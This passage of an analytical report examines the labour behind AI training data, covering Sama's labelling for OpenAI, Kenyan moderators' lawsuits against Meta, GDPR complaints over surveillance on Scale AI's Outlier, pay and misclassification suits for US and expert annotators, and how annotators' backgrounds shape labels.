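Tighanimine and colleagues call this proof that the method is legally viable. It worked in practice, but no court or regulator tested their reading of the law. They argue that the GDPR applies whenever personal data flow into or out of the EU. The regulation's article on territorial scope is narrower, and mainly covers processing connected with an establishment in the EU, or with offering goods to people there or monitoring them. The case for applying the GDPR to Teleperformance is fairly strong because the company has its headquarters in Paris, but a firm with no European office could probably refuse an access request.

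The five workers are fairly presented as a proof of concept, not a representative sample. The documents give these workers' terms precisely, but it would take hundreds more to show what moderators, let alone annotators, usually sign.

### What OpenAI paid for an hour

A worker's contract doesn't show what the client paid. In January 2023, TIME reported that OpenAI had paid Sama $12.50 an hour to label descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence, under three contracts signed in late 2021 and worth about $200,000 in total. TIME used internal documents, payslips and interviews with four workers.

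| Who reported it | Workers' take-home pay per hour | Share of $12.50 |
|---|---|---|
| TIME, lowest | $1.32 | 11% |
| TIME, highest | $2.00 | 16% |
| Sama, lowest | $1.46 | 12% |
| Sama, highest | $3.74 | 30% |

Sama replied that the $12.50 also had to cover offices, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. Any vendor has such costs, so the difference between that rate and workers' pay was not all profit. But take-home pay was low even by Sama's account, and TIME put the minimum wage for a Nairobi receptionist at $1.52 an hour. OpenAI said Sama was responsible for pay and mental health support, and that OpenAI had set no productivity targets.

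Workers said they labelled 150 to 250 passages in a nine-hour shift, while Sama said they labelled 70. The passages ran from about 100 words to well over 1,000. A worker would have had just over two minutes for each passage at 250 a day, and almost eight minutes at 70. The published contracts don't show which figure is right, because they set an hourly price.

The $200,000 order paid for 16,000 hours of labelling at $12.50 an hour. About three dozen people did the work, working roughly 50 shifts each. OpenAI was a small client by industry standards, and it badly needed the filter it was buying, which would keep abusive text out of its chatbot.

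Sama's work for OpenAI ended in February 2022, eight months early. Sama had begun a separate pilot collecting sexual and violent images for OpenAI, some of which were illegal in the United States. OpenAI blamed a miscommunication and said it had never wanted the illegal category. Sama withdrew from the pilot and then from all its work for OpenAI. Because of the withdrawal, most of the labellers moved to projects without the monthly bonus of about $70 for explicit material, and some lost their jobs.

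### The moderators' lawsuits

Daniel Motaung, a South African, moderated Facebook posts at Sama's Nairobi office in 2019 and tried to organise his colleagues. Sama dismissed him, accusing him of bullying and of putting its relationship with Facebook at risk. He sued Sama and Meta in 2022, alleging that they had exploited him and broken up the union. Tighanimine and colleagues describe what happened as joint reprisals by Sama, Meta and Majorel, but the court has yet to rule on this.

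In January 2023 Sama announced that it would stop moderating for Facebook, and Majorel took over the work. Forty-three moderators sued that March, and the number of claimants later grew to 185. They argued that Sama had no lawful grounds for the redundancies and that Majorel had refused to consider them because they had worked at Sama.

Meta argued that a Kenyan court had no authority over it because it had no office in the country and did not trade there. The labour court disagreed in 2023, and the Court of Appeal dismissed Meta's appeals in September 2024. In June 2023 a labour judge also found provisionally that Meta was the moderators' real employer, because they did its work, on its system and to its standards. He ordered the companies to provide proper psychiatric care while the case continued. A final judgment with the same finding would matter to annotators too, because their requesters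 also set the rules, the tools and the required accuracy.

The psychological injuries are the best documented part of the case. In December 2024 the moderators' lawyers filed reports by Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital. He diagnosed post-traumatic stress disorder in all 144 claimants who volunteered for assessment. He classed 81% of cases as severe or extremely severe, usually at least a year after the person had left the job. Many also had anxiety or depression. Meta would not comment on the reports, but said it required contractors to provide counselling and private health care, and that moderators could blur images or view them in black and white.

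Even if none of the other 41 claimants were ill, 78% of the claimants would have the disorder. The rate among all moderators may be lower, because people who felt well had less reason to join the suit. The reports also have no comparison group, and some claimants had fled wars before they took the job.

Hellerstein (2023), in *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*, describes an Ethiopian former university science teacher whom she calls Wabe. A few weeks into his job at Sama, he opened a video of killings in Ethiopia's civil war and recognised people he had grown up with. The job made him watch the war, but he might have had nightmares about it anyway, so it can be hard to separate the effects of the work from those of the war.

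There is much less evidence about annotators. All four of the OpenAI labellers who spoke to TIME said the work had scarred them, and one had recurring visions after reading a passage about a child. Similar injuries are likely among annotators who read disturbing text all day, but not among those who label street scenes.

| Question | Where it stands |
|---|---|
| Can moderators sue Meta in Kenya? | Yes, as the Court of Appeal confirmed in 2024 |
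| Was Meta their employer? | A judge found so provisionally in 2023 |
| Did Sama dismiss them unlawfully, and did Majorel shut them out? | Alleged |
| Did the work cause the injuries, and who must pay? | Doctors have reported, and the companies dispute liability |
| Did the companies punish Motaung for organising? | Alleged |

In November 2026, *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators* (Ngugi, 2026) still described accountability for the moderators' mental health as an open question.

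### The end of Sama

Sama stopped moderating Facebook content in 2023 but continued to do other work for Meta. On 16 April 2026 it gave notice of 1,108 redundancies in Nairobi after Meta ended the contract for that work, according to Capital FM's *Sama to lay off 1,108 Nairobi staff after Meta contract exit* (2026). Sama said it had tried and failed to keep the work.

Kenyan law requires a month's notice and severance of at least 15 days' pay for each completed year of service. The average entry-level worker in the Nairobi trial stayed 25 months, which would mean about a month's wages in severance. A worker whose short contract ran out would usually get nothing, so contract length makes a substantial financial difference to workers when a client leaves.

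Conditions at Sama had also slipped since its 2023 reforms. Tighanimine and colleagues note that its Fairwork score fell back from five out of ten to three in the following assessment. Nabiswa reports in *Outsourcing boom faces scrutiny over cost of digital labour* that more than 100 former workers then sought accountability for what they call exploitative conditions, and a new suit in 2026 added to the older ones. These claims are also allegations.

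Perrigo (2026) reported on 9 November, in *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits*, that Sama had written to its creditors to say it was winding down and selling its assets. Sama blamed the lawsuits. These were surely expensive, but the company had also lost Meta's work seven months earlier, and a closing firm has reason to prefer an explanation that blames its critics.

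If Sama is even partly right, former employees' legal action over bad conditions contributed to job losses among people who still wanted the work, which is the outcome defenders of sweatshop jobs warn about. The moderators could answer that Meta's departure did far more damage, or that a company should not survive if it can do so only by leaving injured workers untreated.

Liquidation also makes it harder to collect any award. Claimants against an insolvent company share what is left after secured creditors are paid, so whether the moderators receive anything could depend on whether Meta was their employer. They will also have to establish which company to claim from. The two Sama workers in the audit worked at the same place, but their confidentiality agreements name different companies, Samasource Kenya Limited and Samasource Kenya Private Limited.

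### Trackers on Outlier

Outlier, Scale AI's current platform for chatbot work, has more than 900,000 freelancers who write prompts and rank or correct answers. On 27 October 2026 the Vienna privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale AI under the GDPR, each for an individual worker. Two went to the Austrian regulator and one each to the regulators in France, Italy and the Netherlands. Rijo (2026) explains in *Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* that Scale has no main establishment in the EU, so no single regulator takes the lead.

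noyb announced the complaints in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers*, together with DiPLab, the research group that surveyed workers in Venezuela and Egypt. DiPLab had published its own investigation on 15 October with Reversing.Works, a collective that reverse-engineers the software used to manage gig workers. The two groups interviewed 35 Europeans who worked for Outlier and recorded the data the site sent from workers' browsers.

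The first complaint is about trackers, pieces of code in a web page that report a visitor's activity to another company. According to EconoTimes' *noyb Files Five EU Privacy Complaints Over Scale AI's Outlier Platform* (2026), a recording made in the Netherlands on 22 May shows connections to trackers associated with LinkedIn, Google and several analytics firms. One of these, Fullstory, allegedly logged cursor and keyboard activity every few seconds, in enough detail for DiPLab to rebuild a work session as a video. The complaints refer to as many as 19 trackers, while Carrer's *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* ("Exploited and watched", 2026) gives a figure of 16, from DiPLab's report.

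The second complaint is that workers repeatedly had to submit identity documents and facial video to the verification company Persona. The third is that Scale never replied to four workers who asked for their data between December 2025 and May 2026. The African moderators had used the same right, and Sama at least sent four folders of documents, so on this account it was more forthcoming than Scale.

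No regulator has ruled on the allegations, which Scale called "unfounded and inaccurate". Scale said that it discloses its practices, that contributors consent to them, and that it needs the tools to prevent fraud, protect clients' secrets and pay people correctly. Contributors switch on Scale's screen recorder themselves.

Fraud is a problem on these platforms, where several people may share an account and some use chatbots to do the work. That could justify identity checks and perhaps screen recording on confidential projects, but it is much harder to justify sharing any data about a worker's session with LinkedIn or Facebook.

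Scale's notice on screen monitoring is also hard to reconcile with its reply. Popular AI (2026), in *The people training AI say they're being surveilled*, points out that Scale relies on its "legitimate interests" under the GDPR, not on consent, for this tool. On monitored projects, the tool can capture the screen about once a minute, and in severe cases a single image can lead to workers losing their account or their pay. Workers who refuse monitoring cannot start or continue paid sessions on those projects, but they keep access to any unmonitored projects available. The notice covers only the screen recorder, so it does not establish the legal basis for the trackers.

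Clara (a pseudonym), a former contributor, told the Italian journalists that batches of tasks appeared without warning and went to whoever clicked first. Waiting for tasks was unpaid. Workers usually had about twenty minutes for a task and received half pay if they took longer. Outlier had advertised $30 to $40 an hour, but the people DiPLab interviewed earned an average of about €1,200 a month, some 30% below their local cost of living.

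Thomas Le Bonniec of DiPLab told Reuters, in remarks relayed by Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), that Outlier offered bonuses of $100 to $200 for 200 tasks in 24 hours. Without a single break, that leaves

$$\frac{24 \times 60}{200} = 7.2 \text{ minutes per task}$$

so nobody could have earned the bonus on tasks that took twenty minutes. It must have applied to much shorter ones, and even those would have taken most of a day and night.

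### Documents, testimony and unusual cases

The Outlier recordings show why it helps to have both workers' accounts and documentary or technical records. A worker can't see a tracker, so she would not mention it in an interview, but a network recording can't show that she hurried because others would take the next task. Similarly, Sama's labellers could not have told a researcher that OpenAI paid $12.50, and a contract would not have recorded that they skipped lunch to keep their jobs.

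Documents can also mislead, because a company may not do everything a contract allows. Many employers reserve the right to move staff and never use it, and lawyers tend to write clauses as broadly as they can. Tighanimine and colleagues sometimes treat a harsh clause as evidence of a harsh practice. The short renewals are better evidence than the relocation clause, because the company actually issued those contracts.

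Court cases are unusual for a different reason. They need someone who is badly hurt or very angry, a lawyer who will work for years without payment, and an opponent with money in a country whose courts will hear the case. The Nairobi moderators had all of this. They worked in one building, shared a dismissal date and could sue Meta. An annotator in Caracas who loses $8 when a platform closes her account has none of it, although her loss is probably far more common. If she complained and the platform quietly paid her, there would be no public record of that either.

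Lawsuits and press attention also focus on the same firm, Sama, which appears in the randomised trial, the largest fieldwork study, the OpenAI investigation, the data audit and the main lawsuits. It employed a few thousand people at its height. It was probably easier to study than its competitors because it claimed to help the poor and wanted outsiders to confirm this. Teleperformance, a vastly bigger firm, gave its former workers far fewer papers.

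### Pay and control

The OpenAI contract adds the hourly price a client paid, which the pay test had lacked. That price was above the US federal minimum wage of $7.25, while the workers earned Kenyan wages. This fits the prediction that pay follows location, but it shifts some of the blame away from OpenAI, which did not pay a Kenyan price. Most of the pay gap arose after OpenAI paid the vendor, which took out overheads, supervisors' pay and its own margin before paying workers. A client that wants its annotators to earn more would therefore have to write their wage into the contract, because a higher price alone might not reach them.

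The contract price doesn't show what the work was worth to OpenAI, which presumably valued a working filter at more than $12.50 an hour, though nobody outside the company knows how much more. The contract also doesn't show what the same labelling would have earned in Ohio, which would be the direct test. Low pay relative to local costs is not confined to poor countries. On Outlier, Europeans with degrees earned more than Kenyans but still too little to live on where they were, and annotators in the United States have also filed wage claims over unpaid time.

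The evidence on control is stronger. The companies kept the right to change hours and duties, left bonus targets out of the contract and renewed a job one week at a time. This evidence comes from the employers' own terms, so it doesn't depend on whether the workers who complained were typical or remembered correctly. Outlier workers had to accept the monitoring or lose the paid session. This is close to what Mau means by economic power, since the company doesn't have to threaten workers who need the money.

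Nothing in the documents prevented workers from resigning for better work, though, and the Teleperformance worker on six months' probation could leave in 15 days. The confidentiality agreements lasted far longer than the jobs, and they could keep workers from learning what their colleagues earned or had negotiated.

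## Annotators in rich countries and highly paid experts

Most of the annotators described so far lived in poorer countries and worked on insecure terms, so it is hard to tell how much of their hardship came from each. Comparing them with Americans who do similar work helps separate the two. Some of these Americans work for the same vendors as people in Kenya and Venezuela, but they have a higher minimum wage, some public assistance and courts in which they can sue the vendor.

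### What American data workers earn

*Ghost Workers in the AI Machine* draws on an online survey of 160 US data workers between April and July 2025 and interviews with 15 of them. The report is by the Alphabet Workers Union (AWU-CWA), a branch of the Communications Workers of America, and TechEquity, a Californian campaign group. Respondents rated search results, checked chatbots' answers and wrote content for 28 vendors, most often Telus, GlobalLogic, Scale AI and WeLocalize.

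The median American respondent earned $15 an hour and had 29 hours of paid work a week, which comes to $22,620 over 52 weeks. This was about 13 times the hourly pay implied by the Kenyan survey, but it was low by American standards because the median American worker across all jobs earned about $24 an hour in 2024. The Egyptian annotators, by contrast, earned slightly more per hour than the average Egyptian.

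The $15 covers only paid time. Two thirds of respondents spent at least three hours a week waiting at their computers for tasks, 26% spent more than eight, and only 30% got paid for such gaps. For someone with the median pay and hours who waits eight unpaid hours, the effective hourly wage is

$$\frac{29 \times \$15}{29 + 8} \approx \$11.76.$$

This is well above the federal minimum of $7.25 but below the minimum in many states. Only 22 respondents had ever calculated this figure for themselves, and 73% of those thought they had earned less than the minimum wage for a time. People who suspect they are underpaid are the most likely to calculate it, so the share among all respondents is probably lower.

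Time limits also cost workers money. A Telus worker described having five paid minutes to check a YouTube video that might last three hours. On one project, a former Outlier worker had two hours to provoke a chatbot into bad behaviour and earned nothing if the attempt failed.

Only 23% of respondents had health insurance from their employer, which matters more in the United States than in most rich countries because insurance there usually comes with a job. A quarter relied on public assistance, mainly food aid and Medicaid, the public health insurance for people with low incomes. The union tested the questionnaire on its own members and then shared it through social media and workers' networks, so these percentages can't be read as estimates for all American data workers. Some figures also conflict, such as the share of independent contractors, which is 23% in one place and 19% in another.

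Despite the complaints, many respondents wanted to keep their jobs if the pay and conditions improved. They liked working from home and choosing their hours, and 34% reported a disability. One GlobalLogic contractor caught Covid three times while working on a campus and returned to online work because each infection left worse symptoms. Oskarina Fuentes similarly annotated at home because of her diabetes. Illness can make people depend on this work even in countries with a stable currency, and vendors benefit from that dependence without having to create it.

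Employment status does not explain the low hourly rates. Part-time employees had the lowest median rate, $14.60, compared with $20.50 for independent contractors and $21.00 for full-time employees. Contractors were more likely to have unpaid training (56%, compared with 10% of full-time employees). The contractor figures are based on about 21 people, but they give little reason to think that an employment contract alone would raise the rate.

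### Experts and their rates

The best-paid annotators write the model answers and checklists used to judge a chatbot's work. AI models can improve at programming by trial and error because a computer can check whether a piece of code runs. No comparable check exists for a financial analysis or an advertisement, so AI companies pay professionals to define good work in those fields, as Josh Dzieza explains in an article for The Verge and New York Magazine, published in Chinese by 凤凰网 as *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026) ("Their new job is teaching AI to replace them").

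The vendor Mercor began in 2023 by matching technology companies with engineers abroad, then changed its business when AI developers kept asking for professionals to produce training data. About 30,000 people now work through it each week. It places them in part-time contracts with OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, according to Bloomberg Law's *Getting Paid to Teach AI to Take Your Job* (2026). Its competitors include Surge AI and Scale AI's Outlier. bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes the workforce as laid-off professionals, underemployed writers, full-time employees who want extra money, and new graduates with advanced degrees.

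The advertised rates are far above any in the surveys. The lawyer's, physicist's and engineer's rates below come from a Bloomberg story summarised in PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026), and the Outlier rates come from an AFP report in Dawn's *Behind generative AI curtain is gruelling, low-paid human work* (2025).

| Worker | Hourly rate | Kind of figure |
|---|---|---|
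| Civil rights lawyer | Up to $400 | Advert |
| Condensed matter physicist | $170 | Advert |
| Software engineer | Up to $120 | Advert |
| Outlier specialist in biology, Malay or coding in Spanish | $30–50 | Advert |
| US independent contractor | $20.50 | Median that workers reported |
| US part-time employee | $14.60 | Median that workers reported |
| Kenyan data worker | About $1.15 | Estimate from reported pay and hours |

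Advertised pay for annotation work is the best case. According to Virginia Lawyers Weekly's *AI company sued for wage theft, misclassification* (2025), Steve McKinney, who sued Scale AI, alleges that it recruited people at $25 to $40 an hour and then cut or refused pay when a task ran over its time limit. The Europeans whom researchers interviewed about Outlier had also earned much less than its adverts suggested. Yang (2026), in *An AI job boom?*, spoke to ten data workers in China and Australia and found that people with doctorates or similar qualifications could earn A$400 to A$800 an hour, but that tasks paying that much were rare and hard to get.

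Some experts do earn high hourly rates, though probably for few hours. EconoTimes' *AI Training Listings Offer Civil Rights Attorneys Up to $400 an Hour* (2026) mentions a radiologist who earned about as much in one hour as another contractor made in a week. Nobody has published records of how many hours experts get, and without them hourly rates are a poor guide to their income.

### Work that stops without notice

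Dzieza's article follows a woman he calls Katya, a former journalist who lost her content marketing work to AI. She saw an advert for copywriting paying from $45 an hour, which led her to Mercor, where an AI program interviewed her. The job required a background check and monitoring software on her laptop. She joined several hundred people who were writing questions, ideal answers and checklists for a "client" whose name they never learned. She enjoyed the work and thought the pay was good.

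Katya's project paused two days after she started, and a few days later a supervisor announced that it was over. She had been saving for the first and last month's rent on a flat. At the advertised $45 an hour, two eight-hour days would have earned her $720, less than the $870 that the median American in the union survey earned in two weeks.

Mercor's next offer came with an induction call 45 minutes after she signed, at half past six on a Sunday evening. She worked until she had to sleep because she feared that this job would disappear too. Almost Social's *The Laid-off Scientists and Lawyers Training AI to Steal Their Careers* (2026) quotes a worker on another project who asked how long the tasks would last because "I'd like to know whether I can sleep or not". Nobody answered, and the workers exchanged tips on staying awake. Venezuelans on Appen kept alarms on through the night for the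 same reason.

Mercor also replaced a project called Musen, which had about 5,000 workers, with one that had a lower hourly rate and a higher limit on weekly hours, according to AI Productivity, a trade website. Some workers could earn more in total under the higher limit, but they would have to work longer.

Vendors monitor experts much as they monitor workers who draw boxes around objects in images. McKinney's complaint alleges that Scale's software took periodic screenshots of workers' computers. Another suit, described by Gazetteer SF, alleges that the software tracked only activity on the computer, so time in meetings and on calls did not count as work. Workers also depend on vendors to keep their data safe. *AI startup Mercor sued over hiring practices and contractors' data handling* (Bindley, 2026) reported at least seven class actions against Mercor within weeks of a data breach.

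### The suits over employment status

American law gives employees a minimum wage and overtime, while independent contractors have to negotiate their own terms. Vendors can therefore save a lot by treating annotators as contractors, and workers who think the label is false can sue for misclassification. California makes this easier than most states. Under its "ABC test", a worker counts as an employee unless the company proves three things:

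- it does not control how the person works;
- the work falls outside its usual business;
- the person runs an independent business of the same kind.

The second condition is a serious problem for a vendor. Scale sells labelled data, so people who label data for it are doing its usual business, however much freedom they have.

McKinney sued Scale in San Francisco in December 2024. Scale agreed to pay $12.5 million while denying liability, and the court has given the settlement preliminary approval, according to King & Siegel's *Scale AI Pays $12.5 Million Over Claims It Built Its AI Pipeline*. King & Siegel thinks Scale would have struggled at trial, but the law firm represents workers in such cases and is not neutral. The settlement covers people who worked as Scale contributors while living in California between December 2020 and February 2026. If lawyers took a third and 10,000 people shared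 the rest, each would get about $830. That would help someone who had done a few weeks of unpaid work, but it would not change how Scale hires.

Clarkson Law Firm, which brought a class action against Scale, filed a similar one against Surge AI in May 2025. The suit alleges that Surge AI gained a "major windfall in labor costs" by misclassifying workers, according to Bloomberg Law's *AI Training Firm Surge AI Hit With Worker Misclassification Suit* (2025). Another group of Outlier workers sued Scale over assignments to write disturbing prompts. Scale told AFP that it warns workers about such topics and lets them stop at any time. The US Department of Labor also investigated Scale but dropped the inquiry.

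A worker named White sued Mercor in a federal court in Texas on 8 May 2026, alleging that the company had misclassified more than 30,000 workers (Koo, 2026, *AI Startup Misclassified 30K Workers, Suit Says*). In June, Mercor asked the judge to send the dispute to arbitration, in which a private arbitrator decides the claim, usually for one worker at a time (Morse, 2026, *AI Startup Says Worker Must Arbitrate Misclassification Suit*). If the judge agrees, most of the 30,000 will probably never bring a claim, because few people would go through arbitration over a few hundred dollars.

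No court is publicly known to have ruled on whether annotators for these vendors are employees. Settlements and arbitration make such a ruling less likely.

### Is the simple work disappearing?

AI models can now do much of the labelling themselves. In 2022 Anthropic trained a chatbot partly on judgements by another model, which picked the less harmful of two answers according to written principles. In 2023 the political scientists Fabrizio Gilardi, Meysam Alizadeh and Maël Kubli found that ChatGPT classified tweets and news articles more accurately than Mechanical Turk workers, for less than a third of a cent per label.

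Expert checklists speed up grading because a model can reuse them. Suppose a lawyer who charges $100 an hour takes four hours to write one, and a model then uses it to grade 1,000 answers. Each grade costs 40 cents, plus a little for computing. Human annotators who grade 12 answers an hour would cost $1.04 per answer at the $12.50 an hour that OpenAI paid Sama. At these invented speeds, the lawyer's checklist is cheaper once the model has graded about 385 answers. An expert's high hourly rate can therefore result in a low price per label, which helps explain why vendors offer some people $400 and others a few cents.

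Most of the evidence that can be dated suggests a shift from simple tasks to harder, more specialized work. In September 2025 Elon Musk's company xAI dismissed about 500 general annotators, roughly a third of its annotation team, and said it would increase its number of specialists tenfold. All ten of Yang's interviewees had received less work over time, and the tasks that remained were harder and took longer. By October 2026, experts made up 30% of the participants on Prolific, a British platform. Simple tasks had already become scarce in Venezuela, and Mechanical Turk has closed.

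None of this evidence measures the total hours of annotation in poorer countries, and automation did not cause every loss. Mechanical Turk's workers had been moving to other platforms for years. Sama lost its contract with Meta and blamed lawsuits for its liquidation. Forecasts of the market's size don't show how many hours people will work either. The consultancy Grand View Research expects spending on data labelling to rise from $3.8 billion in 2024 to more than $17 billion within five years. But an hour with a $400-an-hour lawyer costs as much as 32 hours at Sama's price, so spending could grow fast while the number of people drawing boxes falls.

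Workers in poorer countries could in principle move up to the expert tasks, since many have degrees. Outlier's adverts for Malay speakers and Spanish-speaking programmers suggest some openings, and Mercor was founded on the assumption that skilled engineers abroad were worth hiring. But platforms can exclude people because of where they live, whatever their skills. Yang found that workers in China could not use US platforms and risked a ban if they disguised their location with a VPN. Fuentes, who once expected a career in the oil industry, was working for five platforms by October 2025, at 5 to 25 cents a task.

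Demand is therefore probably moving away from the tasks that brought most annotators in poorer countries into the market. For people with no other income, losing this work would be worse than low pay, as the objection to automating annotation implies.

### The contract or the country

The Alphabet Workers Union's *New Report Details Exploitative Working Conditions of U.S. Data Workers* (2025) concludes that AI companies are driving a "race to the bottom" in rich and poor countries alike. If Americans with master's degrees also wait unpaid, lose accounts without explanation and face impossible time limits, these problems must come from how vendors buy work, not from poverty in Kenya or Venezuela. Vendors buy work in small amounts and at short notice, and promise workers nothing.

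That is convincing for control but much less so for pay. American generalists earn many times what Kenyans do, and there is no sign that their rates are falling towards Kenyan ones. Even within the United States, pay seems to follow local minimum wages, which fits the pay test's prediction that pay depends on where the worker lives. Kirn Gill II, who rates Google searches for Telus, earned $14 an hour in Missouri, where the minimum was $13.75, and expected to lose the job when the minimum rose to $15.

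The experts fit the test less well. A lawyer who earns $400 and a rater who earns $15 may live on the same street, so qualifications clearly matter a lot. This is consistent with the bargaining model, because the lawyer's work is worth more to the buyer and she could earn a lot elsewhere, and either would raise her pay. But it limits Smart and colleagues' argument to work that many people can do. The clearest test would compare the pay of a lawyer in Nairobi with that of one in New York for work on the same checklist, but nobody seems to have published one.

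Highly paid annotators have little more control over their work than other annotators. Mercor's experts could not negotiate the monitoring, the deadlines or the end of a project. Their advantage is that some have other work and can leave. A practising lawyer who loses a project still has her clients, whereas Katya signed up for the next one within days. According to Futurism, the car journalist Peter Valdes-Dapena was laid off in 2024 and now critiques AI-written articles for Mercor. He is in a weaker position than a colleague who still has a newsroom job.

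Yang's interviews give the most direct evidence that vendors know this. Many Chinese annotators quit because of poor pay, which is a problem for firms that want experienced staff. Some firms responded by recruiting disabled people through local government schemes, because they were less likely to leave. Ten interviews can't show how common this practice is, but it is what a buyer with monopsony power would do. The practice also suggests that ordinary workers in China can leave more easily than the low elasticities on Mechanical Turk might imply.

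Location also determines which workers can get compensation afterwards. Scale ran its platforms in many countries, with time limits and automatic deductions that workers could not negotiate. A contributor in Oakland who lost an hour's pay this way can claim from the $12.5 million, but one in Nairobi cannot.

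## Whether annotators' disagreements reflect culture or power

Vendors pay contributors in Oakland and Nairobi very differently, but usually treat them as interchangeable when combining their labels. That is reasonable for finding the cats in a set of photographs, but less so for deciding whether a joke is offensive, because people in the two cities may well disagree. Many researchers attribute such disagreements to culture. Smart and colleagues think power matters too, since an annotator who needs the money may give the answer she thinks the requester wants.

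### How a majority vote hides disagreement

Annotators often disagree for reasons unrelated to culture or power. They get tired, click the wrong button or read vague instructions differently, and some items are hard. In 2014 Barbara Plank, Dirk Hovy and Anders Søgaard examined disagreements over grammatical labels and found that most involved legitimately difficult cases.

Annotators' backgrounds matter more when they judge how people treat each other. *The Consensus Trap* (Munir, Mah and colleagues, 2026), a review of 346 papers on annotation, cites a study in which annotators were significantly more likely to flag hate speech if it targeted their own racial group.

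Requesters usually want one label per item, so they keep the most common answer and discard the others, which leaves no sign in the finished dataset that annotators disagreed. Suppose five annotators, three in Lagos and two in Berlin, are asked whether a joke about a husband who hands his wages to his wife is offensive. Two of the Lagos annotators say it is and the other three people say it isn't, so the dataset records "not offensive". If the vendor had replaced one of the Berlin annotators with a fourth person from Lagos, and she had found the joke offensive, the dataset would have recorded "offensive".

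Suppose, using invented figures, that 70% of potential annotators in Lagos and 20% in Berlin would find the joke offensive. Whether the joke is labeled offensive would then depend heavily on where the annotators were recruited.

| The five annotators | Chance that the majority says "offensive" |
|---|---|
| Five from Lagos | 84% |
| Three from Lagos, two from Berlin | 51% |
| Two from Lagos, three from Berlin | 28% |
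| Five from Berlin | 6% |

A vendor that recruits wherever labour is cheapest that month is therefore partly deciding what counts as offensive, probably without noticing.

### Ratings from several countries

Lora Aroyo and colleagues built *DICES Dataset* (2023) to study this problem in chatbots. It has 1,340 conversations in which people tried to provoke a chatbot into a bad answer, with more than 2.5 million ratings of whether its replies were safe. In the larger part, 173 raters, balanced by gender and between the United States and India, judged 990 conversations. About 72 people answered each question, according to *SimBench* (2025), a benchmark that tests how well AI models imitate human answers. In one conversation, a person says they are fine and the chatbot replies that they needn't talk to it if they don't want to. The raters had to say whether they found this unsafe for any reason.

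With 72 answers, a researcher can see how opinion divides, which is impossible with three. But it is still hard to compare countries on a single conversation. If 36 Americans and 36 Indians rate it and opinion is fairly evenly split, the gap between them has a margin of error of about

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{0.25}{36}+\frac{0.25}{36}} \approx 0.23$$

or 23 percentage points. Pooling hundreds of conversations helps a lot, although the same 173 people rated all of them, and fewer than 90 of those people had to stand for India.

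For D3CODE, a dataset that Aida Mostafazadeh Davani and colleagues released in 2024, over 4,000 annotators in 21 countries judged whether about 4,500 sentences were offensive and answered questions about their moral values. Their judgements differed substantially between regions, and their moral values helped to explain the differences. So nationality may partly be a rough proxy for values that also vary within a country.

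In 2025 a team at Meta asked 15,000 people in five countries which chatbot answers they preferred. Their preferences varied significantly more than the answers that 21 AI models produced. Better recruitment cannot fix this, because annotators who have to choose between two answers written from much the same point of view can't express a different one, wherever they come from.

It is harder to say how much of the disagreement comes from group membership. Tiancheng Hu and Nigel Collier found in 2024 that demographic, social and behavioural facts about annotators explained less than 10% of the variation in existing datasets of subjective judgements. This seems to suggest that culture hardly matters, but such percentages are easy to misread. With two equally large groups in which shares *p₁* and *p₂* find a joke offensive, and an average share of *p̄*, group membership explains

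$$\frac{(p_1-p_2)^2/4}{\bar p\,(1-\bar p)}$$

of the variation. For the joke in Lagos and Berlin this comes to only 25%, although panels from the two cities would usually reach opposite verdicts. If the shares were 65% and 35%, it would be 9%. Even then, five people from the first city would call the joke offensive about three times in four, and five from the second about one time in four.

Both readings of a low percentage are therefore right for different purposes. Knowing that an annotator is Nigerian does little to predict what she thinks of a joke, because Nigerians disagree with one another. But an all-Nigerian panel and an all-German panel may still produce noticeably different datasets.

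### Keeping every annotator's view

Some researchers, who call their approach perspectivism, want datasets to keep the full range of annotators' answers. Developers can publish each annotator's label with some information about the annotator, or train a model to predict, for example, that 40% of people would object to a joke. In jury learning, a model predicts how individual annotators would vote, and the user chooses the make-up of a simulated jury. Munir and colleagues report that changing the jury altered 14% of decisions about whether a comment was toxic.

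The choice of jury made no difference in 86% of cases, and a simple majority vote would probably have been enough for those. The other 14% are presumably the contested cases, which are the reason for having such a system.

The main practical objection to perspectivism is cost, since 72 ratings cost 24 times as much as three. A website also has to either delete a comment or leave it up, so somebody must still decide whose opinion counts. Perspectivism moves that decision from the vendor, who makes it through recruitment, to the people who use the model, so others can at least see and dispute it.

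The method also assumes that each label reflects what the annotator thinks. If she was guessing what the requester wanted, the dataset will record her guess as the view of a Nigerian woman in her twenties.

### WEIRD samples and their mirror image

In 2010 the psychologists Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan pointed out that their field drew conclusions about all humans from studies that relied overwhelmingly on people from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic (WEIRD) societies. These were mostly American and European students, who were unusual on many measures. For example, they are much more susceptible than San foragers in southern Africa to an optical illusion in which two equal lines appear to have different lengths.

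Research on annotation has a similar imbalance. Of the 346 papers that Munir and colleagues reviewed, 72.8% focused on the richer countries of the Global North, 10.1% on the Global South, and 9.5% on both. The review drew on seven English-language conferences, so it may have missed some research from poorer countries.

Many annotators, however, live outside the West. Smart and colleagues ask whether this creates an "inverse WEIRD" effect, in which people in poorer countries label photographs, posts and conversations that come mostly from rich ones. An annotator in Nairobi may miss the sarcasm in a post from Ohio, or not know that a community uses a slur affectionately about itself. A model trained on her labels would then classify Americans' posts according to a Kenyan reading of them.

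The inverse WEIRD effect is plausible, but Smart and colleagues offer it as a question and give no measurements. It is also hard to reconcile with their claim that requesters impose Western categories on annotators through instructions. If the imposition were complete, the labels would reflect the requester's views whether or not the annotator was Kenyan, so the effect requires annotators to have some freedom. Smart and colleagues answer that labels blend the annotator's culture, what she is able to recognise, and her guess about what the requester wants. That is probably right, but without knowing how much each contributes, one could use this explanation to fit almost any result.

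An American experiment shows how hard it is to separate culture from power in annotators' judgments. Maarten Sap and colleagues found that annotators were less likely to call a post offensive if they knew that its language resembled Black American English. Smart and colleagues point out that this information could have helped annotators understand the post, or led them to change their answers to avoid looking racist.

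### Where the categories come from

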